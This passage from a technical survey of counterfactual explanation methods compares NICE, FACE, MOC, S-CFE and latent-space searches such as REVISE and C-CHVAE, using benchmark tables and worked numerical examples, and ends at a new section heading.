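Babaei and colleagues conclude that more realistic counterfactuals are more vulnerable. The HELOC results fit this, but on COMPAS the method with the highest score returned no training records. The choice of non-members may partly explain this. The researchers removed any non-member whose record also occurred in the training set, which on COMPAS leaves mainly people with unusual records. An attack can then do better than guessing just by recognising common profiles. Wachter and colleagues' method would help the attack do this, because its counterfactuals stayed extremely close to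 the ordinary defendants they explained.

On the two large census datasets, the attack was barely better than guessing. Releasing real records is still a privacy risk, because a copied record reveals its contents even if no one can prove it came from the training set.

### NICE, step by step

NICE starts from the nearest real case and keeps only as much of it as the decision requires. Its distance is the Gower distance without the averaging over features. The algorithm has four steps:

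1. Find the nearest training case that belongs to the desired class and that the model classifies correctly.
2. List the features on which this neighbour differs from the factual.
3. For each listed feature, copy the neighbour's value into the current input and query the model. Keep the copy that earns the highest reward.
4. Stop if the decision has changed. Otherwise, remove that feature from the list and return to step 3.

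If NICE copies every listed feature, the result is the neighbour itself, so the search always ends with a valid counterfactual. For ten differing features, it needs at most 55 queries, compared with 1,023 to test every combination.

This saving can lead NICE to change more features than necessary, because it never undoes a copy. Suppose an applicant needs 10 more points. Copying income or savings alone adds 1 point, copying both adds 10, and copying the job adds 2. NICE copies the job first because it adds the most on its own, but then has to copy both income and savings. It returns three changes when two would have been enough.

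Every feature of the result has either its original value or the neighbour's, so the result is never farther from the factual than the neighbour is in L0, L1 or L2. But it can be less realistic than the neighbour. If the factual is a 22-year-old with five years of full-time work and the neighbour is a 30-year-old with twelve, copying only the years of work produces a 22-year-old with twelve years of full-time work, who would have had to start at age 10.

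The four versions of NICE differ in the reward. NICE(none) skips steps 2 to 4 and returns the neighbour. For the others, let g be the gain in the model's score towards the desired class, Δd the added distance from the factual, and e the reconstruction error of an autoencoder before and after the change:

$$R_{\text{spars}} = g, \qquad R_{\text{prox}} = \frac{g}{\Delta d}, \qquad R_{\text{plaus}} = g\,\bigl(e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}\bigr)$$

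As published, the plausibility reward can be positive for a change that is worse in both respects. If a change lowers the score and raises the reconstruction error, both factors are negative, so their product is positive.

*NICE* illustrates the versions with a 52-year-old from the Adult data who works 60 hours a week and has no capital gains. The model predicts that this person earns less than $50,000 a year. The nearest real case is 54, works 50 hours and has capital gains of $5,178. NICE(spars) and NICE(prox) copy only the capital gains. NICE(plaus) also copies the age, probably because people with large capital gains tend to be older. The extra two years make the profile more typical but aren't needed to change the decision.

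### The comparison on 40 datasets

The same paper compares ten algorithms on 40 datasets, using 200 people from each dataset and two classifiers, a neural network and a random forest. It ranks the algorithms from 1 (best) to 10 for each person, and the table shows the average ranks for the neural network. One plausibility column uses the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which NICE(plaus) optimises, and the other uses the average distance to the five nearest training cases. SEDC replaces features with their average or most common value.

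| Method | Success | Sparsity | Proximity | Plausibility (autoencoder) | Plausibility (neighbours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE(none) | 100% | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 | 1.92 |
| NICE(spars) | 100% | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 | 3.86 |
| NICE(prox) | 100% | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 | 3.92 |
| NICE(plaus) | 100% | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 2.76 |
| SEDC | 78% | 3.16 | 4.10 | 5.31 | 5.82 |
| Prototype method | 77% | 5.35 | 4.08 | 5.86 | 6.02 |
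| DiCE | 70% | 3.67 | 4.85 | 6.61 | 6.92 |

The four versions of NICE show the trade-off. The version that returns the real neighbour gives the most plausible counterfactuals but also the most distant, while the versions that optimise sparsity or proximity give closer but less plausible ones. NICE(plaus), which optimises autoencoder error, falls in between on distance. Even on that error, it does not beat the real neighbour with the neural network, and the two are statistically tied with the random forest (2.88 and 2.91).

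The comparison with other algorithms is harder to interpret. An algorithm that finds no counterfactual for a person receives the worst rank for that person, so DiCE's ranks partly reflect its failures to find one. Ranks also don't show how large the differences are. The real neighbour is usually farther from the person than NICE(prox)'s counterfactual, but it could be 10% farther or ten times as far.

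### FACE and the length of a path

A real case can be close and still hard to reach. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) give the example of low-skilled mortgage applicants told to double their salary, which may be hard unless they first gain skills. Their method, FACE, looks for an approved case linked to the applicant's own by a chain of similar real cases.

FACE builds a graph in which each real case is a node. It links two cases if they are at most ε apart and gives the link the weight

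$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat{p}\Bigl(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\Bigr)\; d(x_i, x_j)$$

where p̂ is the estimated density at the midpoint. A link is cheap if it is short and passes through a region with many cases. Two variants use nearest neighbours or the fixed radius ε in place of the density estimate. The user can delete links that describe impossible changes, such as becoming younger, and can set a minimum model confidence and density for the endpoint. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, then finds the cheapest route to any case that qualifies.

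Suppose one approved case is 3 units from the factual, across a gap where the density is 0.01. Another is 4 units away and can be reached in three steps of 2 units through a region with density 0.5. The direct link to the nearer case has a weighted length of 3 × 4.61 = 13.8, while the route to the farther one has a weighted length of 6 × 0.69 = 4.2, so FACE returns the farther case. A table of proximity scores would show only the distance of 4. FACE would look worse than choosing the nearest real case, and the table would not show that the extra unit of distance allowed a route through denser data.

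The path is at least as long as the direct distance to its endpoint, and can be much longer. The direct distance is enough for someone who can jump straight to the new profile, but the path matters for someone who has to get there gradually. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) likewise scores each small segment of a path by its length and its negative log-likelihood.

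The weight formula can produce negative weights, because a density can exceed 1 and its negative logarithm is then below zero. Dijkstra's algorithm does not work with negative weights. Poyiadzi and colleagues assume an estimate between 0 and 1, so an implementation may have to rescale the density.

The results also depend heavily on which cases the graph connects. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, linking each case to two neighbours within a distance of 0.25 produced no counterfactual. Four neighbours within 0.35 gave a good one, and ten within 0.80 gave a bad one. The paper also shows handwritten zeros turning gradually into eights, but reports no measurements of distance or plausibility.

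On large datasets, the graph needs a lot of memory. According to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), the version of FACE in the CARLA library needs memory proportional to the square of the number of cases, so the study used only a fraction of the data. For all 48,842 people in Adult, the graph would have about 2.4 billion entries. Sampling makes it smaller but removes possible endpoints and intermediate cases. The study also applied FACE's changes in random order, which discards the path that distinguishes FACE from a search for the nearest real case.

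A chain of real cases links different people observed at one time, so it shows that the intermediate profiles exist but not that anyone has moved from one to the next. Poyiadzi and colleagues leave comparing these paths with real changes to future work. Showing an applicant the whole path would also disclose several records instead of one.

### Weighted sums, limits and fronts

Artelt and Hammer consider FACE's restriction to training cases a major drawback where data are sparse. A method that searches the whole feature space avoids it, but must decide how much distance to accept for how much realism. With d for distance and ρ for implausibility, it can do so in three ways:

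- **A weighted sum** minimises d + μρ for a chosen weight μ.
- **A hard limit** minimises d among the valid counterfactuals with ρ no greater than a chosen value.
- **A Pareto front** contains every valid counterfactual that no other one dominates. One counterfactual dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

A weighted sum can miss good compromises whatever the weight. Suppose an applicant has three valid counterfactuals:

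| Counterfactual | Distance d | Implausibility ρ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 1 + 9μ |
| B | 6 | 5 | 6 + 5μ |
| C | 9 | 1 | 9 + μ |

None of the three counterfactuals dominates another, so all are on the Pareto front. B has a lower weighted sum than A only if μ is above 1.25, and a lower one than C only if μ is below 0.75, so no weight selects B. As μ passes 1, the choice switches from A, which is near but unrealistic, to C, which is realistic but nine times as far away. Minimizing distance with a hard limit of 5 on implausibility selects B.

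On a graph of distance against implausibility, all counterfactuals with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Minimising the sum moves this line towards the origin until it touches the last available point. B lies beyond the line joining A and C, where the front bulges away from the origin, so the moving line always reaches A or C last. A front with such a bulge is called non-convex. If the approved region, the distance and the implausibility measure are all convex, as with a linear model and a squared Mahalanobis distance, the front has no such bulge. With tree ensembles or categorical features, the front can be non-convex.

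With two objectives, minimizing distance under a hard limit on implausibility can recover the whole Pareto front. If the limit equals the implausibility of a point on the front, no nearer counterfactual can meet it, because that counterfactual would dominate the point. However, there may be no counterfactual that satisfies a hard limit, whereas a weighted sum always returns one, however implausible.

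One can also rank the objectives by priority and use a lower-ranked one only to choose between candidates that the higher-ranked ones do not separate. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) takes this lexicographic approach, which requires choosing a priority order instead of weights.

### Making a density limit solvable

A hard limit on density is easy to write down but can be hard to optimise. A kernel density estimate has a bump at every training case, and even a mixture of a few Gaussians can have separate dense regions with gaps between them. Artelt and Hammer replace the mixture density with its largest single component:

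$$\hat{p}(x') = \max_j\; \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(x' \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j), \qquad \hat{p}(x') \;\le\; p_{\text{mix}}(x') \;\le\; m\,\hat{p}(x')$$

Here π_j is the weight of component j and m is the number of components. For a single component, the density limit is a convex constraint that caps the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the method solves one problem per component and keeps the nearest solution.

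The two inequalities imply that every input that passes the new test has a mixture density of at least δ, and that every input with a mixture density of at least mδ passes. The result is therefore never less realistic than requested, and its distance from the original input lies between the exact minimum distances for the thresholds δ and mδ. With five components, the method may be up to five times as strict as the user intended.

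The condition on the prediction must also be convex. Artelt and Hammer list linear classifiers, linear support vector machines and decision trees among the suitable models. Their method requires the model's parameters and does not extend to arbitrary neural networks.

### MOC and its four objectives

Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, search for the front directly. Their method, MOC, minimises four objectives at once. The validity objective is the gap between the model's output and the desired range Y′:

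$$o_1 = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(x') \in Y' \\ \min_{y' \in Y'} |f(x') - y'| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The other three objectives are the Gower distance from the factual (o₂), the number of changed features (o₃) and the Gower distance to the nearest training case (o₄). That nearest case can belong to any class, not just the desired one.

MOC uses an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over many generations. It starts from altered copies of the factual and is more likely to alter the features that strongly affect this person's prediction. In each generation, it mixes the features of existing candidates and changes some values at random. MOC can draw each new value from that feature's distribution given the other features, which avoids many unrealistic combinations. It can also take candidates from a generator based on random forests. MOC resets a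 few features to their original values to keep the number of changes low.

It then sorts the candidates, placing first those that no other candidate dominates, then those that only the first group dominates, and so on. Within a group, it ranks candidates higher if they differ more from the rest in their objectives and feature values. At the end, it returns every non-dominated candidate from all generations. With the paper's benchmark settings of 20 candidates and 175 generations, the search takes about 3,500 model evaluations.

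In one example, a 22-year-old woman asks for a loan of 5,951 marks over 48 months, and the model gives her a 41% chance of being a good risk. MOC returned 136 counterfactuals, of which only 82 reached the required 50%. The others were on the Pareto front because validity is itself an objective. The unchanged factual, for instance, has the smallest possible distance, so no candidate can dominate it. All the valid counterfactuals shortened the loan, and 86% reduced the amount. A single counterfactual could not show the applicant that every option shortens the loan.

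The front also shows what each gain in realism costs. These are four of MOC's counterfactuals for a woman whom a logistic regression model gives an 89% chance of diabetes:

| Changes | Features changed | Distance from factual | Distance to nearest real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose 120 → 28 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Glucose → 95, body mass index 42 → 15 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Glucose → 80, body mass index → 29, insulin, family history | 4 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
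| Same four features and age 48 → 44 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The counterfactual in the last row is about 70% less distant from a real case than the one in the first row, but it is about two-thirds farther from the factual and changes four more features. A weighted sum would have returned only one row, without showing the alternatives.

The table also shows that this plausibility measure can favor unrealistic counterfactuals. A glucose level of 28 is dangerously low, and another counterfactual on the same front has an impossible level of about 3, yet it is only 0.05 from a real case, half the distance of the first row. The dataset codes some missing glucose readings as zero, so the nearby real case may be one with a missing reading. Several counterfactuals also lower the woman's age or family-history score. MOC lets the user fix such features, but this example left them free to change.

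In a benchmark with ten datasets, MOC's counterfactuals dominated every valid one from DiCE. For Recourse, an integer-programming method for linear models, the share of counterfactuals that MOC dominated ranged from 31% to 100%, because Recourse's were often closer to the factual. Dandl and colleagues leave open how users should choose a counterfactual from the Pareto front. *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (2022) applies the same idea to images and plots a front with the three objectives in its title as axes.

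### S-CFE: few changes and a density term

Sadiku, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *S-CFE*, a paper from the AISTATS conference, combine a weighted sum with a hard limit. In its main form, their method solves

$$\min_{x'}\; \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\ell(x') - \tau\,\hat{q}(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_0 \le m$$

with every feature kept in its allowed range. Here ℓ is the prediction loss and q̂ measures closeness to the desired class, using a kernel density estimate, a Gaussian mixture or nearest neighbours. The user chooses m, the largest number of features that may change.

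The number of changed features jumps between whole numbers, so it gives no gradient to follow. S-CFE handles it separately, using the accelerated proximal gradient algorithm. Each round takes a gradient step on the smooth terms and moves any out-of-range values back into range. It then keeps the m most important changes and resets every other feature to its original value. To speed up the search, the algorithm moves a little further in the direction of the latest progress before the next round. The experiments use 200 rounds and search for suitable weights separately for each case. The algorithm converges under mild conditions, but possibly only to a local solution.

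The table compares the Gaussian-mixture version with two others. DCFE also uses gradients and a density-based term, but it encourages sparsity with an L1 penalty. A local outlier factor near 1 indicates a normal point.

| Model and data | Method | L0 | L2 | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, house prices | S-CFE | 1.00 | 2.62 | 1.20 |
| | Artelt and Hammer | 1.13 | 1.61 | 1.31 |
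| Linear, wines | S-CFE | 1.00 | 2.09 | 0.98 |
| | Artelt and Hammer | 1.37 | 1.39 | 0.99 |
| Neural network, house prices | S-CFE | 2.00 | 2.91 | 1.12 |
| | DCFE | 6.86 | 3.50 | 1.27 |
| Neural network, wines | S-CFE | 2.00 | 3.44 | 0.98 |
| | DCFE | 7.13 | 3.21 | 1.03 |
| Neural network, MNIST | S-CFE | 25 | 6.74 | 1.21 |
| | DCFE | 118 | 8.06 | 1.32 |

For neural networks, S-CFE changed far fewer features than DCFE at a broadly similar distance. Its counts of exactly 1, 2 and 25 changed features match the limits it was given, so they show only that the limits worked. It is more informative that nearly all the counterfactuals remained valid and typical of the data under such tight limits.

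For linear models, the three versions of S-CFE produced counterfactuals 50% to 90% farther away than Artelt and Hammer's method did, although Sadiku and colleagues describe their distances as comparable or slightly better. The sparsity in those tests is also less useful than it looks, because the researchers had first compressed the data into eight principal components. Each component combines the original features, so changing one generally changes many of them.

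(The L2 values for the neural networks don't fit the stated preparation of the data. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, two changes cannot produce an L2 distance above 1.41. Either the distances use another scale or the counterfactuals left the observed range.)

Turning a handwritten 9 into a 4 by altering few pixels shows why the method needs both its sparsity and plausibility terms. With sparsity alone, the result resembles an adversarial attack, because the label changes but the image does not become a convincing 4. With plausibility alone, the result is also unrealistic, perhaps because the densest point under a simple pixel model need not look like any real digit. With both, the result is a recognisable 4 that keeps most of the original strokes.

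### The access each method needs

| Method | From the model | From the data |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest real case | Predicted labels | Training cases |
| NICE | Scores | Training cases with true labels, plus an autoencoder for NICE(plaus) |
| FACE | Class probabilities | Training cases, plus a density estimate in one variant |
| MOC | Class probabilities or numerical predictions | Training cases |
| Artelt and Hammer | Parameters | A Gaussian mixture for the desired class |
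| S-CFE | Gradients | A differentiable density or neighbour term for the desired class |

The first four methods are model-agnostic. NICE needs scores because a label alone does not show which copied feature brought the applicant closer to approval. The nearest real case and FACE need the model only to label the stored cases. They can then explain any number of decisions without querying it again.

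A gradient-based method can run using only queries to the model, but it is slow. In the 40-dataset comparison, DiCE had to work without gradients and took about 131 seconds per explanation for the neural network and 34 minutes for the random forest. Every version of NICE averaged 2.1 seconds or less.

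## Searching in the latent space of an autoencoder

A counterfactual search can move through the latent space of a generative model, which is its compressed representation of the data, and consider only inputs that the generative model produces. This can keep the search near real data without returning real cases or checking a density at every step. If the generated inputs are all realistic, so is the counterfactual. But generative models also alter features irrelevant to the decision, so the counterfactual can be farther from the factual than necessary for realism.

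### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

Some plausibility measures use an autoencoder to check whether an input looks real. An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder E compresses an input x into a short code z, and the decoder D reconstructs the input from z as D(E(x)). Because the code is too small to store every detail, the networks have to use patterns in the data. If income and savings usually rise together, one number in the code can represent both, and changing that number changes both features of the decoded applicant.

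Training a plain autoencoder does not control what the decoder does with codes that lie between those of the training cases, so it may turn them into nonsense. A variational autoencoder (VAE) reduces this problem. Its encoder returns a distribution q(z|x) over codes, usually a Gaussian, and training draws a code from this distribution before decoding it. The two networks minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\bigl[\log p(x \mid z)\bigr] \;+\; \text{KL}\bigl(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)$$

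The first term is large when the decoder gives the original input a low probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q(z|x) is from a fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. The first term pushes the codes of different inputs apart so that the decoder can distinguish them, and the second pulls them together around the origin. The codes therefore leave fewer gaps, and neighbouring codes usually decode to similar inputs. (The negative of this loss is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of x, so many papers call it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.)

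### Three ways to search

Most latent-space methods follow the same procedure:

1. Encode the factual to get its code, E(x).
2. Move to a new code z.
3. Decode it to get a candidate, D(z).
4. Query the model on the candidate.
5. Stop if the prediction has changed to the desired one. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The methods differ in how they choose the next code and in what keeps the result close to the factual. REVISE, the method that Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019) present in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, takes gradient steps in latent space to reduce

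$$\ell\bigl(f(D(z)),\, y'\bigr) + \lambda\, d\bigl(x, D(z)\bigr)$$

REVISE's objective is close to Wachter and colleagues', but the search changes z instead of x′, and λ weights the distance. The distance is still measured between original features. Despite the "black-box" in its paper's title, REVISE needs the gradients of the explained model.

C-CHVAE needs only its predicted labels. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, argue that no one has a natural measure of the distance between, say, two occupations, and that an autoencoder can learn similarity from the data instead. They therefore look for the shortest latent step δ that changes the prediction:

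$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\bigl(D(E(x) + \delta)\bigr) \neq f(x)$$

The algorithm draws random codes from a thin shell around E(x), decodes them and queries the model. If no prediction changes, it moves on to the next shell outwards. If some do, it returns the candidate whose code is nearest to E(x). If the search leaves the range of the training codes, the algorithm reports that no counterfactual is consistent with the data. (The same three researchers used a latent method in 2020 to test whether recommendations survive a change of model.)

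C-CHVAE also gives the encoder and decoder the features that cannot change, such as age, and holds them fixed during the search. A 22-year-old therefore stays 22, and the decoder fills in the other features with values that suit a 22-year-old. The decoder models each of these other features with its own type of distribution. In the paper's credit experiment, it uses a log-normal distribution for monthly income and a Poisson distribution for the number of late payments, so it cannot produce a negative value for either.

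Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) designed *Latent-CF* as a simple baseline for other methods. It uses a plain autoencoder and takes gradient steps until the model's output is close to a target probability, usually 50%. The objective has no distance term, so only the starting point and the stopping rule keep the result near the factual. Replacing the autoencoder with a VAE made little difference in their tests.

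On images of handwritten fours and nines, gradient descent on the original features changed 96.9% of the pixels, while *Latent-CF* changed 29.7%, mainly because the decoder leaves the black border unchanged. Searching the latent space can therefore change fewer features than searching the original features. On loan data with six features, both methods changed all five numerical features and never the length of the loan. The table shows one borrower who the model predicted would default.

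| | Original | Direct search | *Latent-CF* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of default | 94.6% | 50.0% | 48.5% |
| Annual income | $51,000 | $79,500 | $52,300 |
| Loan amount | $22,000 | $13,300 | $12,600 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 18.8 | 12.4 | 12.7 |
| FICO credit score | 589 | 654 | 656 |
| Interest rate | 9.2% | 7.8% | 11.3% |

The two counterfactuals agree on most features, but the latent one raises income by $1,300 instead of $28,500. It also raises the interest rate, which no borrower would choose. *Latent-CF* had the better average realism score on these loans, at 0.0431 compared with 0.0387. But that score averages the density of each feature separately, so it cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values.

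### The CARLA benchmark of 2021

Pawelczyk and colleagues used their CARLA library to test 11 methods on Adult, COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit (GMC), a dataset for predicting whether a borrower will run into financial distress. On each dataset they explained a small neural network and a logistic regression model. The comparison included two latent methods, REVISE and CLUE, but not C-CHVAE. CLUE steers the latent search towards inputs the model is certain about.

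The benchmark reports L0 and L1 but not L2. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the methods that account for correlations between features separately from those that do not. Of the methods that account for correlations, REVISE had the lowest L1 in three of the four combinations of dataset and model they discuss, although the graph-based FACE was close behind. REVISE and CLUE had the worst L0 of these methods. Of the methods that ignore correlations, DiCE was among the best on L0, and CEM, a gradient method that penalises both L1 and L2, had the lowest L1.

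The next table compares the two latent methods with three direct ones on neighbour agreement, again with five neighbours, and on unneeded changes. A change is unneeded if undoing it alone would not lose the approval. Each cell gives the result for the neural network first, then for logistic regression.

| Method | Agreement, Adult | Agreement, GMC | Unneeded changes, Adult | Unneeded changes, GMC |
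|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.20 / 0.62 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 8.65 / 7.92 | 9.50 / 9.59 |
| CLUE | 0.82 / 0.33 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 8.05 / 7.30 | 9.39 / 9.56 |
| DiCE | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.58 / 0.61 |
| Growing Spheres | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.49 | 3.77 / 3.94 | 6.64 / 5.29 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.23 / 0.16 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 4.45 / 1.67 | 6.56 / 6.12 |

The latent methods' perfect agreement on GMC is less impressive than it looks, because about 93% of the borrowers belong to the desired class, so almost any typical borrower has neighbours whom the model approves. On Adult, where only 24% of people have high incomes, the latent methods were unreliable. With the neural network, REVISE scored roughly as it would if its counterfactuals were placed at random among the census records.

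A likely reason is that the VAE in REVISE learns what people in general look like, and most people in Adult have lower incomes. The search stops as soon as the prediction changes, so it can end at a profile that is typical of the whole population but surrounded by people for whom the model still predicts a lower income. The benchmark also includes CEM with and without a VAE penalty for unrealistic inputs, which is a more direct test of what a VAE adds. On Adult, the penalty lowered neighbour agreement from 0.26 to 0.12 for the neural network but raised it from 0.20 to 0.43 for logistic regression.

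The latent methods also changed almost every feature. On GMC, which has ten input features, REVISE made on average more than nine changes that one could undo individually, though not necessarily all together, without losing the new prediction. Age is the only GMC feature that the benchmark treats as fixed, yet REVISE changed it in about 97% of cases. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute the poor L0 results to the decoder's imprecise reconstruction.

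The exact rankings deserve some caution. Furman and colleagues point out that CARLA does not fully standardize the models, data preparation or feature constraints, so differences between studies that use it may come from the set-up.

A decoded profile can contradict itself. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, the target profile REVISE produces for a credit card customer has a highest bill of 1,549 over the last six months and a most recent bill of 2,060. The most recent bill is one of those six, so it cannot exceed the highest. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction and suggest that searching the original features with explicit constraints could avoid it.

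Results on images look better. In an example from *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, REVISE turns a handwritten 9 into a recognisable 7, while Wachter and colleagues' method returns an image almost indistinguishable from the 9. Critics object that the VAE may hide what the classifier has learned, though the classifier still affects the result. Joshi and colleagues trained a hair-colour classifier on photographs in which everyone with black hair was male and everyone with blond hair was female. When REVISE changed the hair colour for this classifier, it altered the person's apparent gender more often than for a less biased one.

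### Where the extra distance comes from

One can split the total change from the factual x to a decoded counterfactual D(z′) into two parts:

$$D(z') - x \;=\; \underbrace{D(E(x)) - x}_{\text{reconstruction error}} \;+\; \underbrace{D(z') - D(E(x))}_{\text{search}}$$

Even with no reconstruction error and a perfect search, the counterfactual may not be the closest one, because the decoder can produce only some of the possible inputs. An artificial example from the C-CHVAE paper isolates this effect. The data form three clusters, and the model approves any case whose second feature exceeds 6. For cases in the lower right cluster, Growing Spheres raises only the second feature, which puts the counterfactuals in a corner with no data. C-CHVAE mostly returns points in regions with data, so it has to change the first feature too.

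The same pattern appeared on real credit data. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci compared C-CHVAE with three direct methods on GMC and HELOC, mostly using logistic regression. C-CHVAE produced fewer outliers, by up to 20 percentage points on GMC, and more of its counterfactuals were connected to correctly classified real cases. However, it required larger percentile shifts on the most affected feature in both datasets, and a larger total shift on GMC. These comparisons do not separate the extra distance needed for realism from extra distance with other causes.

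Reconstruction error adds distance before the search begins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lender records income, savings and years in the current job, all standardised. Its autoencoder averages the three features into a single latent number, then decodes by returning that number for each feature. An applicant at (−1.0, −0.4, −0.1) has the code −0.5, so the reconstruction is (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Encoding and decoding alone have changed all three features, with a total L1 change of 1.0. The table shows what happens if the model approves anyone whose income reaches a given level.

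| Income needed | Method | Counterfactual | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | Closest | (−0.95, −0.4, −0.1) | 1 | 0.05 |
| −0.95 | Latent search | (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 3 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | Closest | (0.2, −0.4, −0.1) | 1 | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | Latent search | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 3 | 2.10 |

In the first case, the model already approves the reconstruction, so the latent search ends without taking a step. The resulting counterfactual is 20 times as far from the applicant as the closest one, and it has less savings and fewer years in the job. These changes are unnecessary for realism, because an applicant with slightly more income and the same savings and job would be about as realistic as the original. In the second case, the latent counterfactual is only 1.75 times as far away as the closest one. Reconstruction error therefore matters most for people who are close to approval.

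A distance penalty like the one in REVISE cannot remove this error, because the search can only choose among the decoder's outputs. In the example, no code gives an L1 distance below 0.9. Joshi and colleagues' results for credit card customers suggest the same problem. When they raised the weight on distance from 0.00001 to 10, the average latent step for a linear classifier grew about 70-fold, from 0.0067 to 0.48, but the average distance between the original and the changed features stayed between 3,607.4 and 3,607.9. For a neural network, that distance stayed between 3,672.6 and 3,672.8. If the search had caused most of the distance, a 70-fold longer step should have affected it. Reconstruction error is more likely to have caused most of it, although Joshi and colleagues do not discuss this.

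REVISE changed a median of nine features at every setting, compared with two for an integer-programming method designed to make few changes. But that method's individual changes could be extreme, such as raising the most recent payment from 80 to 6,010 for the customer with the contradictory bills.

Finally, a short step in latent space can be a long one in the original features, which adds distance. Suppose a decoder turns the code (z₁, z₂) into the features (z₁, 10z₂). A latent step of 0.1 changes the first feature by 0.1 or the second by 1, depending on its direction. C-CHVAE minimises the latent step, so it treats these two changes as equally small. Following the gradient in latent space can also add distance. If the model approves the applicant once the sum of the two features has risen by 2, the gradient points along (1, 10). Following it changes the second feature 100 times as much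 as the first, and the applicant is approved at an L2 distance of 1.98. Raising each feature by 1 would also lead to approval, at a distance of only 1.41.

### Correcting the latent distance

Measuring each latent step by the change it causes in the decoded features can correct the mismatch between distances in the latent space and the data space. Let J be the decoder's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each feature changes with each latent coordinate. A small latent step Δz changes the features by about JΔz, and the squared length of that change is ΔzᵀJᵀJΔz. The matrix JᵀJ therefore gives the data-space length of a small latent step. Such a rule for measuring length, which can vary from point to point, is called a Riemannian metric.

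Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, add a second term for the decoder's uncertainty:

$$M(z) = J_\mu^{\top} J_\mu + J_\sigma^{\top} J_\sigma, \qquad z_{\text{new}} = z - \eta\,\frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}, \qquad r = M(z)^{-1}\,\nabla \ell$$

Here μ is the decoder's average output for a code, σ is its uncertainty about each feature, J_μ and J_σ are their Jacobians, η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the prediction loss. Pegios and colleagues make σ small near the codes of training cases and larger farther away, so the second term penalizes steps that leave the data or cross a gap. In a test on an artificial surface with a hole in the middle, ordinary gradient descent went through the hole, while the corrected search avoided it.

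In the example with features (z₁, 10z₂) and constant uncertainty, M has 1 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the gradient (1, 10) by the inverse of M gives (1, 0.1), and a step in this direction raises both features equally. The corrected search therefore finds the shortest change, at a distance of 1.41.

Pegios and colleagues compared ordinary and corrected gradient steps on Adult and GMC, using the same VAE with five latent dimensions. The table gives the averages for Adult after 100 steps. The REVISE-style penalty applies to the distance from the factual.

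| Search | Penalty | L0 | L1 | L2 | Distance to nearest training case | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 7.08 | 3.37 | 2.58 | 0.33 | 99% |
| Ordinary | yes | 6.37 | 1.72 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 99% |
| Riemannian | no | 6.02 | 1.44 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Riemannian | yes | 6.03 | 1.17 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 95% |

The Riemannian search came closer both to the factual and to real data. This does not contradict the inequality between the closest and the plausible counterfactual, because the ordinary search had gone farther than realism required. (As with Williams and colleagues' results, the L2 figures are probably squared. Without the penalty, the distance itself then fell by about 45%, not 69%.)

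Part of the difference comes from the set-up. Each search ran for a fixed number of steps instead of stopping when the prediction changed, and the ordinary search moved faster. Without the penalty, it reached an average confidence of 94%, compared with 85% for the Riemannian search, so it had gone farther past the decision boundary. With the penalty, stopping the ordinary search after 50 steps reduced its L1 distance to 1.60, close to the Riemannian search's 1.44. When Pegios and colleagues compared counterfactuals at equal confidence, the Riemannian ones were still closer to both the factual and the data.

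The advantage was smaller on GMC. Without the penalty, the average L1 distance after 100 steps fell from 1.79 to 1.52, but validity fell from 100% to 92%. Since the averages cover only valid counterfactuals, some of the improvement may come from leaving out difficult cases. A second version, which also uses the explained model's last hidden layer to measure distance, had a lower average L1 distance on GMC (1.44) but moved farther than the basic Riemannian version to reach the same confidence.

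The Riemannian correction does not address reconstruction error. This version of Adult has six numerical features, and the Riemannian search changed 6.02 features on average, so it probably changed all six for almost everyone. It also changed nearly one immutable feature per person, most likely age. Both versions of the search need gradients, so neither can be used on a lender's random forest. The correction also depends on good estimates of the decoder's uncertainty, and Pegios and colleagues note that current methods for obtaining these estimates work only in low-dimensional latent spaces.

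### LAPACE and the path to a typical case

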